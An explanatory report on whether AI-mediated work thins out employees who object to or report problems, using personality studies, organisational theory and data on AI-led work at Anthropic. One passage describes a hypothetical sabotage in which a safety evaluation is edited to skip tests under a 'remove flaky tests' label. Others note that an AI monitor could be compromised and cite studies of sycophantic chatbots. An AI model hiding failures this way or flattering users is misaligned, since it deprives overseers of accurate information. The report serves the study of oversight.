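# Does working with AI weed out the people who challenge, escalate and report?

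## The worry and the claims it consists of

Oversight of artificial intelligence consists of the people and procedures that can notice, question, stop or correct what an AI system or its developer does. Software handles part of it, but much still depends on employees who see a problem and say so. AI is also changing the conditions under which employees speak up. In AI-mediated work, a person's tasks, messages, evaluation or hiring pass through AI systems. The worry is that such work will leave organisations with too few people who object, because it rewards agreeable people, makes everyone quieter, or puts fewer people in a position to notice problems.

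Suppose an engineer at a company developing AI models finds that a two-week safety test ran for only four days. The release document lists the test as complete. The team lead looked at the early results and thought they were clear enough, so nobody has quite lied. The engineer can drop the matter, raise it with the lead, take it to someone above the lead, or report it outside the company.

Silence means knowingly withholding a concern, or information that the organisation could use, so an engineer who drops a concern is silent only if they still think something is wrong. *Reading the Wind*, a study of how leaders' negative emotions affect employees, distinguishes silence from "low voice", which may mean only that a person has nothing to report. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, separates silence out of resignation, where people expect nothing to change, from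 silence out of fear for themselves. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation, should reduce silence out of fear. It does less for silence out of resignation, because an engineer who has seen three earlier warnings lead to no change may feel safe and still say nothing.

Raising the matter with the lead is voice, which means speaking up at work with ideas or concerns. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, stresses that voice is voluntary and that upward voice goes to someone higher in the organisation. Researchers divide voice by content, and *Social Undermining and Promotive Voice* credits this distinction to Liang and colleagues. Promotive voice suggests improvements, as when the engineer proposes an automatic alert for tests that end early. Prohibitive voice warns of harm, as when the engineer says that four days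 of data cannot support a release. Oversight needs the warnings most, and a company could collect more suggestions every year while the warnings stopped. Dissent is narrower than voice because it means openly disagreeing with a decision, a superior or a majority. Telling the lead that stopping the test was a mistake is dissent, but proposing an alert is not.

If the lead dismisses the concern, the engineer can escalate by taking it to someone with more authority inside the organisation, such as the head of safety. Whether this is also whistleblowing depends on the definition. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a restrictive one, under which the whistleblower makes a public accusation against the organisation. Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, adopt this definition and take it to mean that the disclosure must go to an outside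 body able to correct the problem and must not be part of the person's job. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, used a much broader definition, under which a whistleblower is any current or former member who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone inside or outside the organisation who may be able to act.

The wider definition suits the study of oversight better. People who report outside the company have usually tried inside first, so counting only external reports misses most of what happened. Also, many of the people who would spot a shortened safety test are employed to do so, and Jubb's definition leaves them out. Near and Miceli include them, and point out that auditors too can come under unofficial pressure to keep quiet. They cite a US Defense Department auditor who alleged an involuntary transfer after reporting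 a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. This report therefore uses "whistleblowing" in the wider sense below, and states "internal" or "external" each time.

The line between escalation and whistleblowing is still somewhat unclear. Near and Miceli exclude mere suggestions for improving legitimate practices from whistleblowing, so an engineer who escalates a concern only about poor science in the short test is not a whistleblower. But they leave open whether reporting wrongdoing up the ordinary chain of command differs from reporting it in other ways.

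### What agreeableness is

Psychologists describe personality by where a person falls on each of a handful of broad traits. The Big Five traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The HEXACO model, which grew out of studies of personality words in European and Asian languages, has six traits: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to Experience. The models differ most in how they divide up decent behaviour towards others. The Big Five puts most of it under agreeableness, the trait of being cooperative, trusting and averse to conflict. In HEXACO, Honesty-Humility covers being sincere, fair and unwilling to exploit others, and agreeableness is narrower, something like patience and forgiveness.

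That division matters for the worry because an office yes-man could be someone who avoids conflict or someone who flatters for gain. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe high scorers on one component of agreeableness as people who avoid arguments and go along with others' suggestions even when these may be unreasonable. People who flatter to get what they want score low on a separate trait, Honesty-Humility, and can also be stubborn and quick to anger. If AI-mediated work turned out to reward flattery, it would favour less honest people, whether or not they were agreeable. Lee and Ashton also measure kindness separately from agreeableness, on an altruism scale that covers soft-heartedness towards people in need.

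Big Five agreeableness is itself a mixture. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, split it into politeness, which is respect for others and for social norms, and compassion, which is emotional concern for others. They had 560 people play games with money. In the dictator game, a player divides a fixed sum with a partner who must accept, so every gift costs the giver. In the generosity game, the player's own payoff is fixed, so giving costs nothing. Honesty-Humility predicted larger gifts only when giving was costly, while irritability and anger predicted smaller gifts only when it was free. Politeness, unlike compassion, was associated with giving across the games. Splitting money is very different from challenging a boss, but the results show that the "nice" traits predict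 different behavior.

Politeness and compassion could give the engineer conflicting reasons. Respect for norms is a reason to leave the lead's decision alone, while concern for the people whom the model might harm is a reason to speak. Fischer and colleagues include a similar conflict in their theory. They expect agreeable people to be readier to see a practice as wrong, feel responsible for it and make personal sacrifices for others, but also to prefer an internal complaint to an external report out of loyalty. Because Fischer and colleagues use Jubb's definition, they would not count an agreeable engineer who goes only to the head of safety as a whistleblower, though the engineer may well be one under the wider definition.

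### Where oversight needs someone to object

A company that develops advanced AI models typically tests a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, reviews the results against its own standards, decides whether to release it, and then monitors it in use. At each step, somebody has to be willing to tell colleagues who want to move on that the work is not good enough. For example, an evaluator has to be willing to call a test incomplete, and a reviewer has to be willing to refuse to sign off.

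Outsiders mostly cannot do this for them. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a December 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, argued that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, regulators and even AI workers to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. It added that dangers may come from models a company runs internally, long before any release. Whistleblowing is not the only way where regulators or independent auditors can inspect for themselves. But even an inspector would have trouble finding the four-day test in a document that calls it complete, unless someone who was there pointed it out.

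At a deployer, an organisation that uses AI systems in its own operations, an objector by contrast mostly has to overrule a machine. For example, a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer checks a score, or a programmer checks code that an AI agent wrote. One obstacle is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. This can happen through inattention or misplaced trust, without any lack of courage. But often a colleague has endorsed the output, and rejecting it means contradicting them too.

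For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about this sort of work. In answer to an open question about good and bad practice, 630 respondents said that a sender should at least read and verify AI-supported work before passing it on, and 165 expressed annoyance at colleagues who treat the model's answer as final. One complained of co-workers who run a generic AI review instead of reviewing code themselves. So these employees want colleagues who check and push back. The survey covered a single company and recorded what employees expect of each other, not whether they do it.

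### Four claims and three effects

The worry runs together four claims that call for different evidence:

1. AI-mediated work rewards agreeableness. Records of whom employers hire, promote and keep would test this most directly. Experiments in which people or AI systems rate candidates come next.
2. Agreeable people dissent less. Personality studies bear on this, provided they measure conduct. Fischer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's intention to blow the whistle had almost no correlation (0.05) with actually doing so. It rested on only two studies, but it is reason enough to distrust questionnaires about hypothetical wrongdoing.
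3. Working with AI makes people quieter, or leaves fewer witnesses. Experiments that assign people at random to work with or without AI can test the quietness. For the witnesses one needs to know who actually looks at what once an AI system has taken over a task.
4. Oversight fails without such dissent. The evidence comes from accident investigations and from events inside companies. It leans towards disasters, since nobody investigates the occasions when everyone kept quiet and nothing happened.

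The claims about agreeableness raise a concern about oversight only if they are all true. If AI-mediated work favours agreeable people but they object to serious problems as readily as anyone else, the change of staff does not weaken oversight. The claim about quieter people and missing witnesses does not depend on any premise about personality. If automatic checks or outside inspectors catch the same problems that dissent would, the other claims may still matter to employees, but they are no longer a safety concern.

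The claims rest on three ways the shortened test could go unreported. In a selection effect, the company has hired, promoted or kept different people, and whoever now has the engineer's job is less inclined to argue. In a behavioural effect, the same engineer has the job but working conditions have changed. For example, an AI assistant may have already called the four-day result adequate, or the engineer may suspect that software scans staff messages for signs of disloyalty. In a witness effect, the engineer would have objected but never gets the chance, because an AI agent ran the test and wrote the summary, and no person saw when the test stopped. This last case isn't silence in the strict sense, because nobody is withholding anything.

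Counting reports will not distinguish these claims. If $n$ people can see that the test ended early and each objects independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one objects is $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten witnesses and a one-in-five chance each, that is about 89%. Halving everyone's willingness, through selection or changed conditions, lowers it to 65%, and halving the number of witnesses instead lowers it to 67%. An outside observer would see much the same decline in either case, but legal protection for whistleblowers might restore people's willingness and would do nothing about missing witnesses.

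The numbers are only an illustration, and real witnesses influence one another. Fischer and colleagues expect each person to feel less responsible as more people know, which would partly offset the effect of having fewer witnesses. However, they also mention a 1991 study in which reporting was more common when there were more bystanders.

No study appears to have traced the whole chain from AI-mediated work, to a change in who speaks up, to a failure of oversight. The closest research covers single links, sometimes outside the workplace. Participants in research by Choudhuri and colleagues thought ordinary disagreement from a colleague might start to feel rude as AI grows more agreeable. The paper leaves open whether that happens.

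Experiments on sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant, give the worry some support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with a chatbot over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But the conversations were about private life and did not involve contradicting a superior. It is also unclear whether sycophantic AI would make employees more or less likely to object at work. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that it made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Employees affected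 in this way might well object more.

*AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes a workplace experiment that is closer to the question but has not yet been run. It would randomly assign about 2,000 management consultants to one of three conditions: no structured way of speaking up, a survey backed by a human coach, or a weekly conversation with an AI agent. Tamme and Levin suspect that the AI agent will gather more usable information but leave people feeling less heard. The experiment would code suggestions as promotive (ideas for improvement) or prohibitive (warnings) and count how many the firm implements, so it could show whether warnings in particular become rarer when people speak to an AI agent. However, its final outcome is each consultant's performance rating, which can be good even if the consultant has never stopped anything.

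## Theory: how an organisation could lose its dissenters

An organisation can lose the people who object without anybody deciding to get rid of them. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations gradually fill up with similar people. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the members who care most about quality may be the first to leave. Both theories concern selection, so they help explain who ends up in the engineer's job. They don't cover whether that person ever sees that the safety test stopped after four days, which AI may be changing faster.

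### Attraction, selection and attrition

Schneider set out his theory in a presidential address to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes its premise that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". On this view, an office is cautious or combative mainly because of who works there. The theory describes a cycle in which people apply to organisations whose members seem like them (attraction), the organisation hires the applicants who most resemble its staff (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Each round makes the staff a little more alike, and that staff then attracts and chooses the next recruits.

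Suppose an AI company's teams dislike argument. Someone who enjoys arguing may not apply, or may be turned down by an interviewer who only considers whether candidates will get on with the team. If hired, they may tire of being the only person who asks about shortened tests, and leave. This can happen even if nobody wants a compliant staff. AI-mediated work could strengthen the cycle, for example if the company screened every applicant with a system trained on the ratings of its current employees.

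But the theory predicts that people in an organisation will become more alike, not necessarily more agreeable. A company whose founders liked to argue should become more argumentative over the years. So Schneider's cycle supports the worry only where agreeable people already set the norm, or where working with AI changes what it takes to fit in. The cycle also takes time. A company that doubles its staff in a year changes mostly through hiring, and attrition has much less time to have an effect.

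The evidence for the attraction step is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* describes a test in which people with job offers from two organisations accepted the one they found more attractive. If like attracts like, the two groups should have differed. They did differ in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. The study concluded that people attracted to different organisations are substantially similar. This counts against a strong version of the theory, but only at the attraction step, because an employer could still hire and lose people selectively from a pool of similar applicants. The study also didn't measure willingness to argue.

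People in a company may be alike partly because it hired many of them for the same line of work. *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process* (Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones, 1998) tested the theory's predictions on 681 people in five organisations. The relationship between intention to leave and several personality variables varied with both the organisation people worked for and the attributes of their occupation. A programmer who used to write code and now mostly directs AI agents has in effect changed occupation, and the new one may suit different people. However, the study measured intentions to leave, and many people who intend to leave never do.

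A dissenter is also not necessarily a misfit. An engineer who objects to the four-day test because the company promised two weeks may fit its declared values better than the team lead. Schneider's theory gives no particular reason to expect that engineer to leave.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* tried to explain, among other things, why the Nigerian railways had performed so badly even though competition from trucks should have forced them to improve. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts his explanation that the businesses that needed to ship cargo, which would have complained the loudest, had quickly switched to trucks. Because the government owned and subsidised the railways, the managers did not much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman thought that public schools might suffer in the same way if the parents keenest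 on good education moved their children to private ones. Their departure might spur the administrators to act, but the loss of their complaints would probably do more harm.

The argument holds only if the same people are quick to notice a decline, ready to complain about it and able to go elsewhere, and if the organisation can manage without them. Hirschman (1994) applies it to members as well as customers, arguing that voice suffers badly when the most valuable members leave. An engineer good enough to spot the flaw in a safety test is probably good enough to find another job. If that engineer leaves and the company can hire a replacement within a month, the release document stays unchanged and the team has one fewer critic.

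Loyalty slows the loss of dissenters. *Taking Voice Seriously* describes it as a characteristic that keeps some people in an organisation they are unhappy with. Hirschman argued that customers who stay need not be "dumbly faithful", as economists had assumed, because those worried about dangerous cars could join together and press the makers for safer ones. Joining together matters even more for employees, since a team lead can ignore one engineer more easily than eight. So a selection effect could cause a behavioural one, because when a few critics leave, those who stay lose their allies and may become quieter.

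Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that exit can signal dissatisfaction and lead a group to change its practices, but a resignation alone reveals little about the reason for it. An engineer who leaves for "a new opportunity" has told nobody about the test. One who resigns in public and explains why comes closer to what Hirschman meant by voice. He wrote that the hippies of his day, by making their withdrawal from American society so spectacular, were closer to voice than the pioneers who had simply moved on. Former employees can also report externally, but only what they saw before they left.

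Hirschman also came to doubt his own assumption that people treat voice as a chore to be kept to a minimum. The protests that followed the American invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University reminded him that speaking out can sometimes be fulfilling, and that people then seek it out. If some employees feel that way about safety, an organisation that is easy to leave may lose its milder critics while the most determined stay and argue.

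A more serious difficulty is that the railways' customers and the pupils' parents were not employees, which I think is decisive for predictions about AI companies. Unlike a parent, an employee who speaks up can lose pay, a promotion or the job. A good outside offer therefore makes it safer for an employee to speak up as well as easier to leave. Shares that an engineer would forfeit by resigning have the opposite effect, since they discourage leaving and give the engineer more to lose by annoying the company. If AI made jobs scarcer, more critics might stay and fewer might speak up, and the theory does not predict the net result.

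### How much could selection matter?

A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for selection to do serious damage. Suppose that each employee has some readiness to report, that readiness follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) across the workforce, and that people above a certain threshold report the wrongdoing they see. An employer then selects people on a trait, such as agreeableness, that correlates with readiness. Average readiness moves by

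$$\text{shift in readiness} = r \times S$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the trait and readiness to report, and $S$ is the strength of selection, meaning how far the employer has moved the average of the trait. The unit for both shifts is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.

If a company lost the less agreeable half of its workforce, which would be very harsh selection, average agreeableness would rise by about 0.8 standard deviations. Losing only the least agreeable tenth would raise it by about 0.2. Employers also rarely select on a trait directly. If a company kept the better-rated half of its staff, and ratings correlated at 0.3 with agreeableness, average agreeableness would rise by about 0.24 standard deviations.

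In the harsh case, the drop in reporting depends on the correlation between agreeableness and readiness to report. Research on employees who saw wrongdoing provides a starting rate of 26% of witnesses reporting. With a correlation of −0.05, where agreeableness hardly matters, readiness falls by 0.04 standard deviations and the rate drops to about 25%. With a correlation of −0.25, readiness falls by 0.2 standard deviations and the rate drops to about 20%. The next section uses personality studies to consider which correlation is nearer the truth.

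Some kinds of reporting, such as going to a regulator about one's own employer, are probably much rarer. Suppose only 2% of witnesses would do it. Oversight may need just one report, and the chance that at least one of $n$ witnesses reports is again $1-(1-p)^n$. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

| | Witnesses who report, starting from 26% | Witnesses who report, starting from 2% | Chance of at least one report from 50 witnesses (2% start) | Chance of at least one report from 10 witnesses (2% start) |
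|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 26% | 2% | 64% | 18% |
| Harsh selection, correlation −0.05 | 25% | 1.8% | 60% | 17% |
| Harsh selection, correlation −0.25 | 20% | 1.2% | 46% | 11% |

Selection reduces rare acts proportionally more than common ones. With the stronger correlation, a 26% rate falls by less than a quarter, but a 2% rate falls by about two fifths, because the people who would report are at the far end of the curve. Losing witnesses does more harm than selection in this model. Cutting their number from 50 to 10 lowers the chance of a report from 64% to 18%, while the harshest selection in the table lowers it only to 46%. Selection with the weak correlation lowers it as much as removing five of the 50 witnesses would, and selection with the strong correlation as much as removing 20.

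The model makes several assumptions that could be wrong. It treats readiness as normally distributed, but at a rate of 2% the result depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where the reporters may be unusual for reasons unrelated to personality, such as having savings or a lawyer in the family. It also assumes that selection leaves the spread of readiness unchanged. Removing the less agreeable half narrows the spread a little, and with the stronger correlation that would lower the 46% by about four more points. Finally, $r$ is the correlation with an underlying readiness that no one can observe directly. A correlation with a yes-or-no record of who reported would be smaller, so a weak correlation in such a record may reflect a somewhat stronger link with readiness.

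The most important assumption is that witnesses decide independently. Fifty people who have the same manager and read the same AI-written summary may all reach the same decision. If they always did, the chance of a report would be 2% however many of them there were. Each person may also feel less responsible when many others know. If the probability that each witness reports were inversely proportional to the number of witnesses, ten witnesses would each report with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one report would be about 65%, almost the same as with 50 witnesses at 2% each, so losing 40 witnesses would not reduce the chance of a report. But if more bystanders generally mean more reporting, as in the 1991 study that Fischer and colleagues mention, losing witnesses is even worse than the table suggests. The model therefore supports the conclusion that a large fall in the number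 of witnesses matters more than a plausible change in their personalities, unless the remaining witnesses become much readier to act.

### Fewer people who see the work

At AI companies, the number of people who see a given piece of work may well be falling. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its October prospectus for a stock market listing. In the third quarter of 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the updated prospectus, quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If an engineer read all of their own code in 2024 and still reads the same amount, they now read about 2% of it.

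Code volume is a crude measure, though. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution. Some of the code is also for work that nobody used to do. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude would otherwise have gone undone, such as building convenient dashboards. For these tasks, AI has added to the work that people may not see closely, without displacing any human witness.

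Research decisions matter more than lines of code, and AI has quickly taken on more of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that leading means making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the share was 1% in March, that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of it. Agents also pass dozens of separate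 tasks to sub-agents, which puts more of the work two steps away from any person.

This is recent. At the time of the staff survey, employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it, and they generally supervised Claude actively. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, where someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. To choose the next step, a researcher would ordinarily have to look hard at the results so far. For example, an engineer who had to decide what to do after day four of a safety test would know that the test never ran for a fifth day.

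Anthropic is only one company, and perhaps an unusual one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generated half of the new code at Google, which suggests the same trend at a lower level. None of these figures measures how many people witness the work. A company could automate nearly all of its coding and still have several people read every safety result.

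Still, there is good reason to expect people who direct and review work to notice less than people who do it. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers who do less of the work themselves could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to identify errors. They add that people may instruct coding agents without supervising them, that automated researchers produce more output for each person to review, and that companies may employ fewer researchers. Time pressure could make the remaining reviewers careless.

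Misconduct is often harder to see than an ordinary error because each step may look normal. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that human staff may lose the context they need to report misconduct. In its example, someone changes a safety evaluation to skip three test cases and labels the change "remove flaky tests" (tests that fail at random). This might be sabotage, an attempt to hide a model's failures, or routine tidying. To find out, one would check who approved the change, whether anyone had documented the random failures, and whether better tests replaced the old ones. A person who had run those tests every week might know at once that they had never been flaky, but a reviewer who sees only a summary reading "evaluation suite updated, all tests pass" has no reason to check.

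Chan and colleagues also make a reasonable case that automation will reveal more than it hides. AI systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and other records, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. Organisations can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. If agents take over routine coding, researchers could use the time they save for oversight, although Chan and colleagues concede that they might use it to make models more capable. They also compare AI to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended, without handling every machine instruction.

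Anthropic's monitoring is an example of this. According to Reuters, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. The checks averaged more than 370 a second, too many for any team of people to do by hand.

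Automation may create evidence that would not otherwise exist. A team lead who types an instruction to an agent to stop a test early leaves a record, whereas telling a colleague in the corridor would leave none. But the colleague would have known about the instruction and might have objected on the spot. The log is useful only if someone later has a reason to open it, understands the entry and is willing to raise it. Screening individual actions does not solve this, because stopping a test is permissible and the wrongdoing is calling the test complete afterwards.

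How far automated review can make up for missing witnesses therefore depends on what it looks for and who receives the results. *AIs as Whistleblowers* accepts that AI monitoring can be far more comprehensive than human auditing, but warns that someone could compromise the monitor or the team that runs it. This risk is one of its reasons for wanting AI systems to report misconduct themselves. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that there was little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. One remedy they propose is for companies to assess how well their oversight worked in past cases, though they rate this as the most laborious of their methods for tracking oversight. Europa Press reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the data it uses to judge its own pace of development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.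 The company also said that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

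## Personality studies: are disagreeable people the ones who object?

In the calculation above, harsh selection for agreeableness hardly reduced the number of reports at a correlation of −0.05, but reduced it by almost a quarter at −0.25. Psychological studies of speaking up in a discussion, refusing an order and reporting wrongdoing help to choose between these correlations. Agreeable people spoke up less and obeyed more, but those who saw wrongdoing reported it about as often as anyone else.

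There is little research on this question. Gruys, Stewart and Bowling (2010), in *Choosing to Report*, noted that earlier work had not explored the personalities of employees who report their colleagues' misconduct. Fischer (2023), in *Personality and Whistleblowing*, searched three databases in 2022 for published articles linking broad traits to whistleblowing. The search returned four, one of which had not actually measured broad traits.

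### Speaking up and disobeying

In a laboratory study of 276 people, *Voice and cooperative behavior as contrasting forms of contextual performance*, LePine and Van Dyne (2001) found that more agreeable people cooperated more but showed less voice, meaning constructive communication aimed at change. On this evidence, an employer who chose people for their cooperativeness would hear fewer suggestions for change from them. They also found that personality mattered more for voice and cooperation than for task performance, while cognitive ability mattered more for task performance. Hiring purely on ability would therefore probably not much change who speaks up.

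Constructive suggestions are closer to promotive voice than to a warning that a product is unsafe, and laboratory participants don't risk their careers by speaking up. In 2011, *Dispositional antecedents of demonstration and usefulness of voice* was still one of the few studies of personality and voice in a field setting. Pooled results suggest that the good predictors of who speaks up include openness, extraversion and conscientiousness, traits that seem to describe an energetic, curious colleague more than a quarrelsome one.

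Defying a boss is different, and the best evidence on it comes from a fake game show. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had tested whether ordinary people would give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. A French team moved the procedure into a television studio. Participants from the Paris area thought they were filming a pilot episode. Each asked a man in a closed chamber 27 questions and gave him a shock for every wrong answer, starting at 20 volts and rising in 20-volt steps to 460. The shocks were fake, and the man was an accomplice whose recorded cries turned into pleas to stop and then silence. If a participant hesitated, the host had five prompts to urge them on. In the standard version, 81% obeyed to the end.

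Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, telephoned the participants eight months later for what looked like an unrelated opinion poll. Sixty-six of them described themselves using a list of 40 adjectives. The strongest shock a person had given correlated at 0.26 with agreeableness and 0.34 with conscientiousness. The correlations with extraversion, openness and neuroticism were close to zero. For traits that follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone more agreeable than average has about a 58% chance of being more obedient than average, compared with 42% for someone less agreeable than average.

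With only 66 people, that estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.03 (negligible) to 0.47 (large). The study also measured personality afterwards, when someone who had gone to 460 volts might have come to think of themselves as cooperative. Bègue and colleagues reply that these traits are fairly stable and that the eight-month delay would have weakened any such effect. That is reasonable, but only measuring personality beforehand could settle it.

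The link between agreeableness and obedience is also partly a matter of definition because, as Bègue and colleagues point out, one standard version of the Big Five treats compliance as a component of agreeableness. The situation seems to have mattered more than personality. When the host left the stage and participants had to continue alone, obedience fell to 28%, though only seven people played that version.

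### Reporting wrongdoing

Studies of whistleblowing have had different results. In 2010 Bjørkelo and colleagues asked about 500 Norwegian municipal employees whether they had ever blown the whistle. Fischer and colleagues put the correlation between whistleblowing and Big Five agreeableness at −0.05. With that many respondents the margin of error is about ±0.09, so a true correlation of −0.25 is very unlikely, at least for that question and that workforce.

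Yet people often cite the Norwegian study as evidence that whistleblowers are disagreeable. The reason is that Bjørkelo and colleagues also ran a regression, which compares people who are alike on the other traits, and in that analysis lower agreeableness did go with more whistleblowing. Both results can be true. Extraverts in the study blew the whistle more often (a correlation of 0.26), and extraverts also tend to be somewhat agreeable. Suppose that extraversion and agreeableness correlated at 0.30, about the figure in the game-show sample. Then the association between agreeableness ($A$) and whistleblowing ($W$) among equally extraverted ($E$) people would be

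$$\beta_A = \frac{r_{AW} - r_{AE}\,r_{EW}}{1 - r_{AE}^2} = \frac{-0.05 - 0.30 \times 0.26}{1 - 0.30^2} \approx -0.14$$

The raw −0.05 is the better figure for the question of selection, because a company that favours agreeable people also gets whatever extraversion tends to come with agreeableness.

In a 2012 experiment, Bocchiaro and colleagues observed what people did instead of asking them. A researcher asked university students to write a testimonial for a potentially harmful study. Students could comply, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee by leaving a note in a postbox. Agreeableness, this time in the narrower HEXACO sense of patience and forgiveness, correlated at 0.07 with reporting. This is a weak test of the link with personality because, leaving aside the students who refused without telling anyone, only about 12 of 128 reported.

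In *Personality Effects on Two Types of Whistleblowing Decisions*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2025) used a much larger sample and registered their predictions in advance. They asked 724 people to fill in a HEXACO personality questionnaire and, a week later, to imagine being a doctor in an overcrowded hospital that was discharging patients early. Agreeableness made no difference to whether participants said they would disclose the practice, or to whether they would disclose it internally or externally. All six traits together explained 3% of the variation in the decision to disclose.

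The study can also be used to test whether yes-men in particular are less willing to disclose, because it measured flexibility, the component of HEXACO agreeableness that covers avoiding arguments. In an appendix to Fischer's dissertation that breaks the hospital results down by component, flexible people were about as willing to disclose as anyone else (odds ratio 0.90, where 1 means no difference). However, answers to the three flexibility questions correlated poorly with one another, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

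Fischer also studied remembered behaviour in 874 members of a German online panel. This study is probably the most useful for oversight because it separates noticing wrongdoing from reporting it. Of those who worked under a supervisor, 199 had seen an illegal, immoral or illegitimate practice under their employer's control, most often discrimination or safety violations. About half of these witnesses had told someone able to act, the great majority of them internally. Agreeable witnesses were as likely to report as disagreeable ones, and the average agreeableness of those who reported and those who didn't differed by 0.02 standard deviations.

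### Honesty and initiative

If agreeableness does not distinguish the people who report, other traits might. In *Business Ethics in Organizations*, Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016) built a game in which reporting cost real money. They paired students as the manager and employee of a company division. For counting digits, the manager earned 6 units of play money a round and the employee earned 4, which the researchers exchanged for euros at the end. From the sixth of 16 rounds, the manager also received 10 units a round to pass on to a real charity for children who had lost their parents to HIV. A manager who kept the donation had to share it with the employee, whose income doubled to 8. The employee could accept this or report the manager to headquarters. Reporting sent all later donations to the charity but cut the employee's pay to 3 a round.

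Of 111 managers, 88 took the donation at least once, and 33 of their employees reported them. The reporters scored clearly higher on Honesty-Humility (3.38 against 3.00 on a five-point scale), and a one-point higher score was associated with an increase of at least 37 percentage points in the probability of reporting. Fairness and lack of greed accounted for most of this association. Altruism, or soft-heartedness, predicted reporting only weakly. Of the 33 reporters, 23 accepted their share for a while before reporting.

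This is some of the strongest evidence that any trait predicts reporting, but it has weaknesses. The participants were students who answered a shortened questionnaire after the game, when having just given up money to stop a fraud may well have made some of them feel more honest. The game also suits the trait unusually well, because silence was profitable and Honesty-Humility includes being unwilling to profit at others' expense. In the postbox experiment, where students gained no money by keeping quiet, the correlation with Honesty-Humility was only 0.02. Fischer suggests that the results differed because reporting cost students money only in the game. If so, Honesty-Humility should matter more at a company whose employees hold valuable shares than at one where they gain nothing by staying silent.

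Whistleblowers may also tend to take the initiative. *Predicting employee reactions to perceived organizational wrongdoing* (Miceli, Near and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of more than 3,000 members of US organisations to study proactive personality, a tendency to change one's surroundings instead of adapting to them. Fischer and colleagues give its correlation with whistleblowing as 0.25. Some of this correlation could arise because reporting wrongdoing leads people to describe themselves as more proactive afterwards. Proactive people also tend to be extraverted and open to experience, which fits the results on voice.

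The table collects the correlations. A positive figure for the game show means more obedience, while in every other row it means more reporting.

| Study | What people did | Agreeableness | Other traits that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bègue and colleagues, 66 people | Gave shocks when told to | 0.26 (Big Five) | Conscientiousness 0.34 |
| Bjørkelo and colleagues, about 500 | Recalled blowing the whistle | −0.05 (Big Five) | Extraversion 0.26 |
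| Bocchiaro and colleagues, 128 | Reported a researcher to an ethics committee | 0.07 (HEXACO) | Emotionality −0.25, openness 0.23 |
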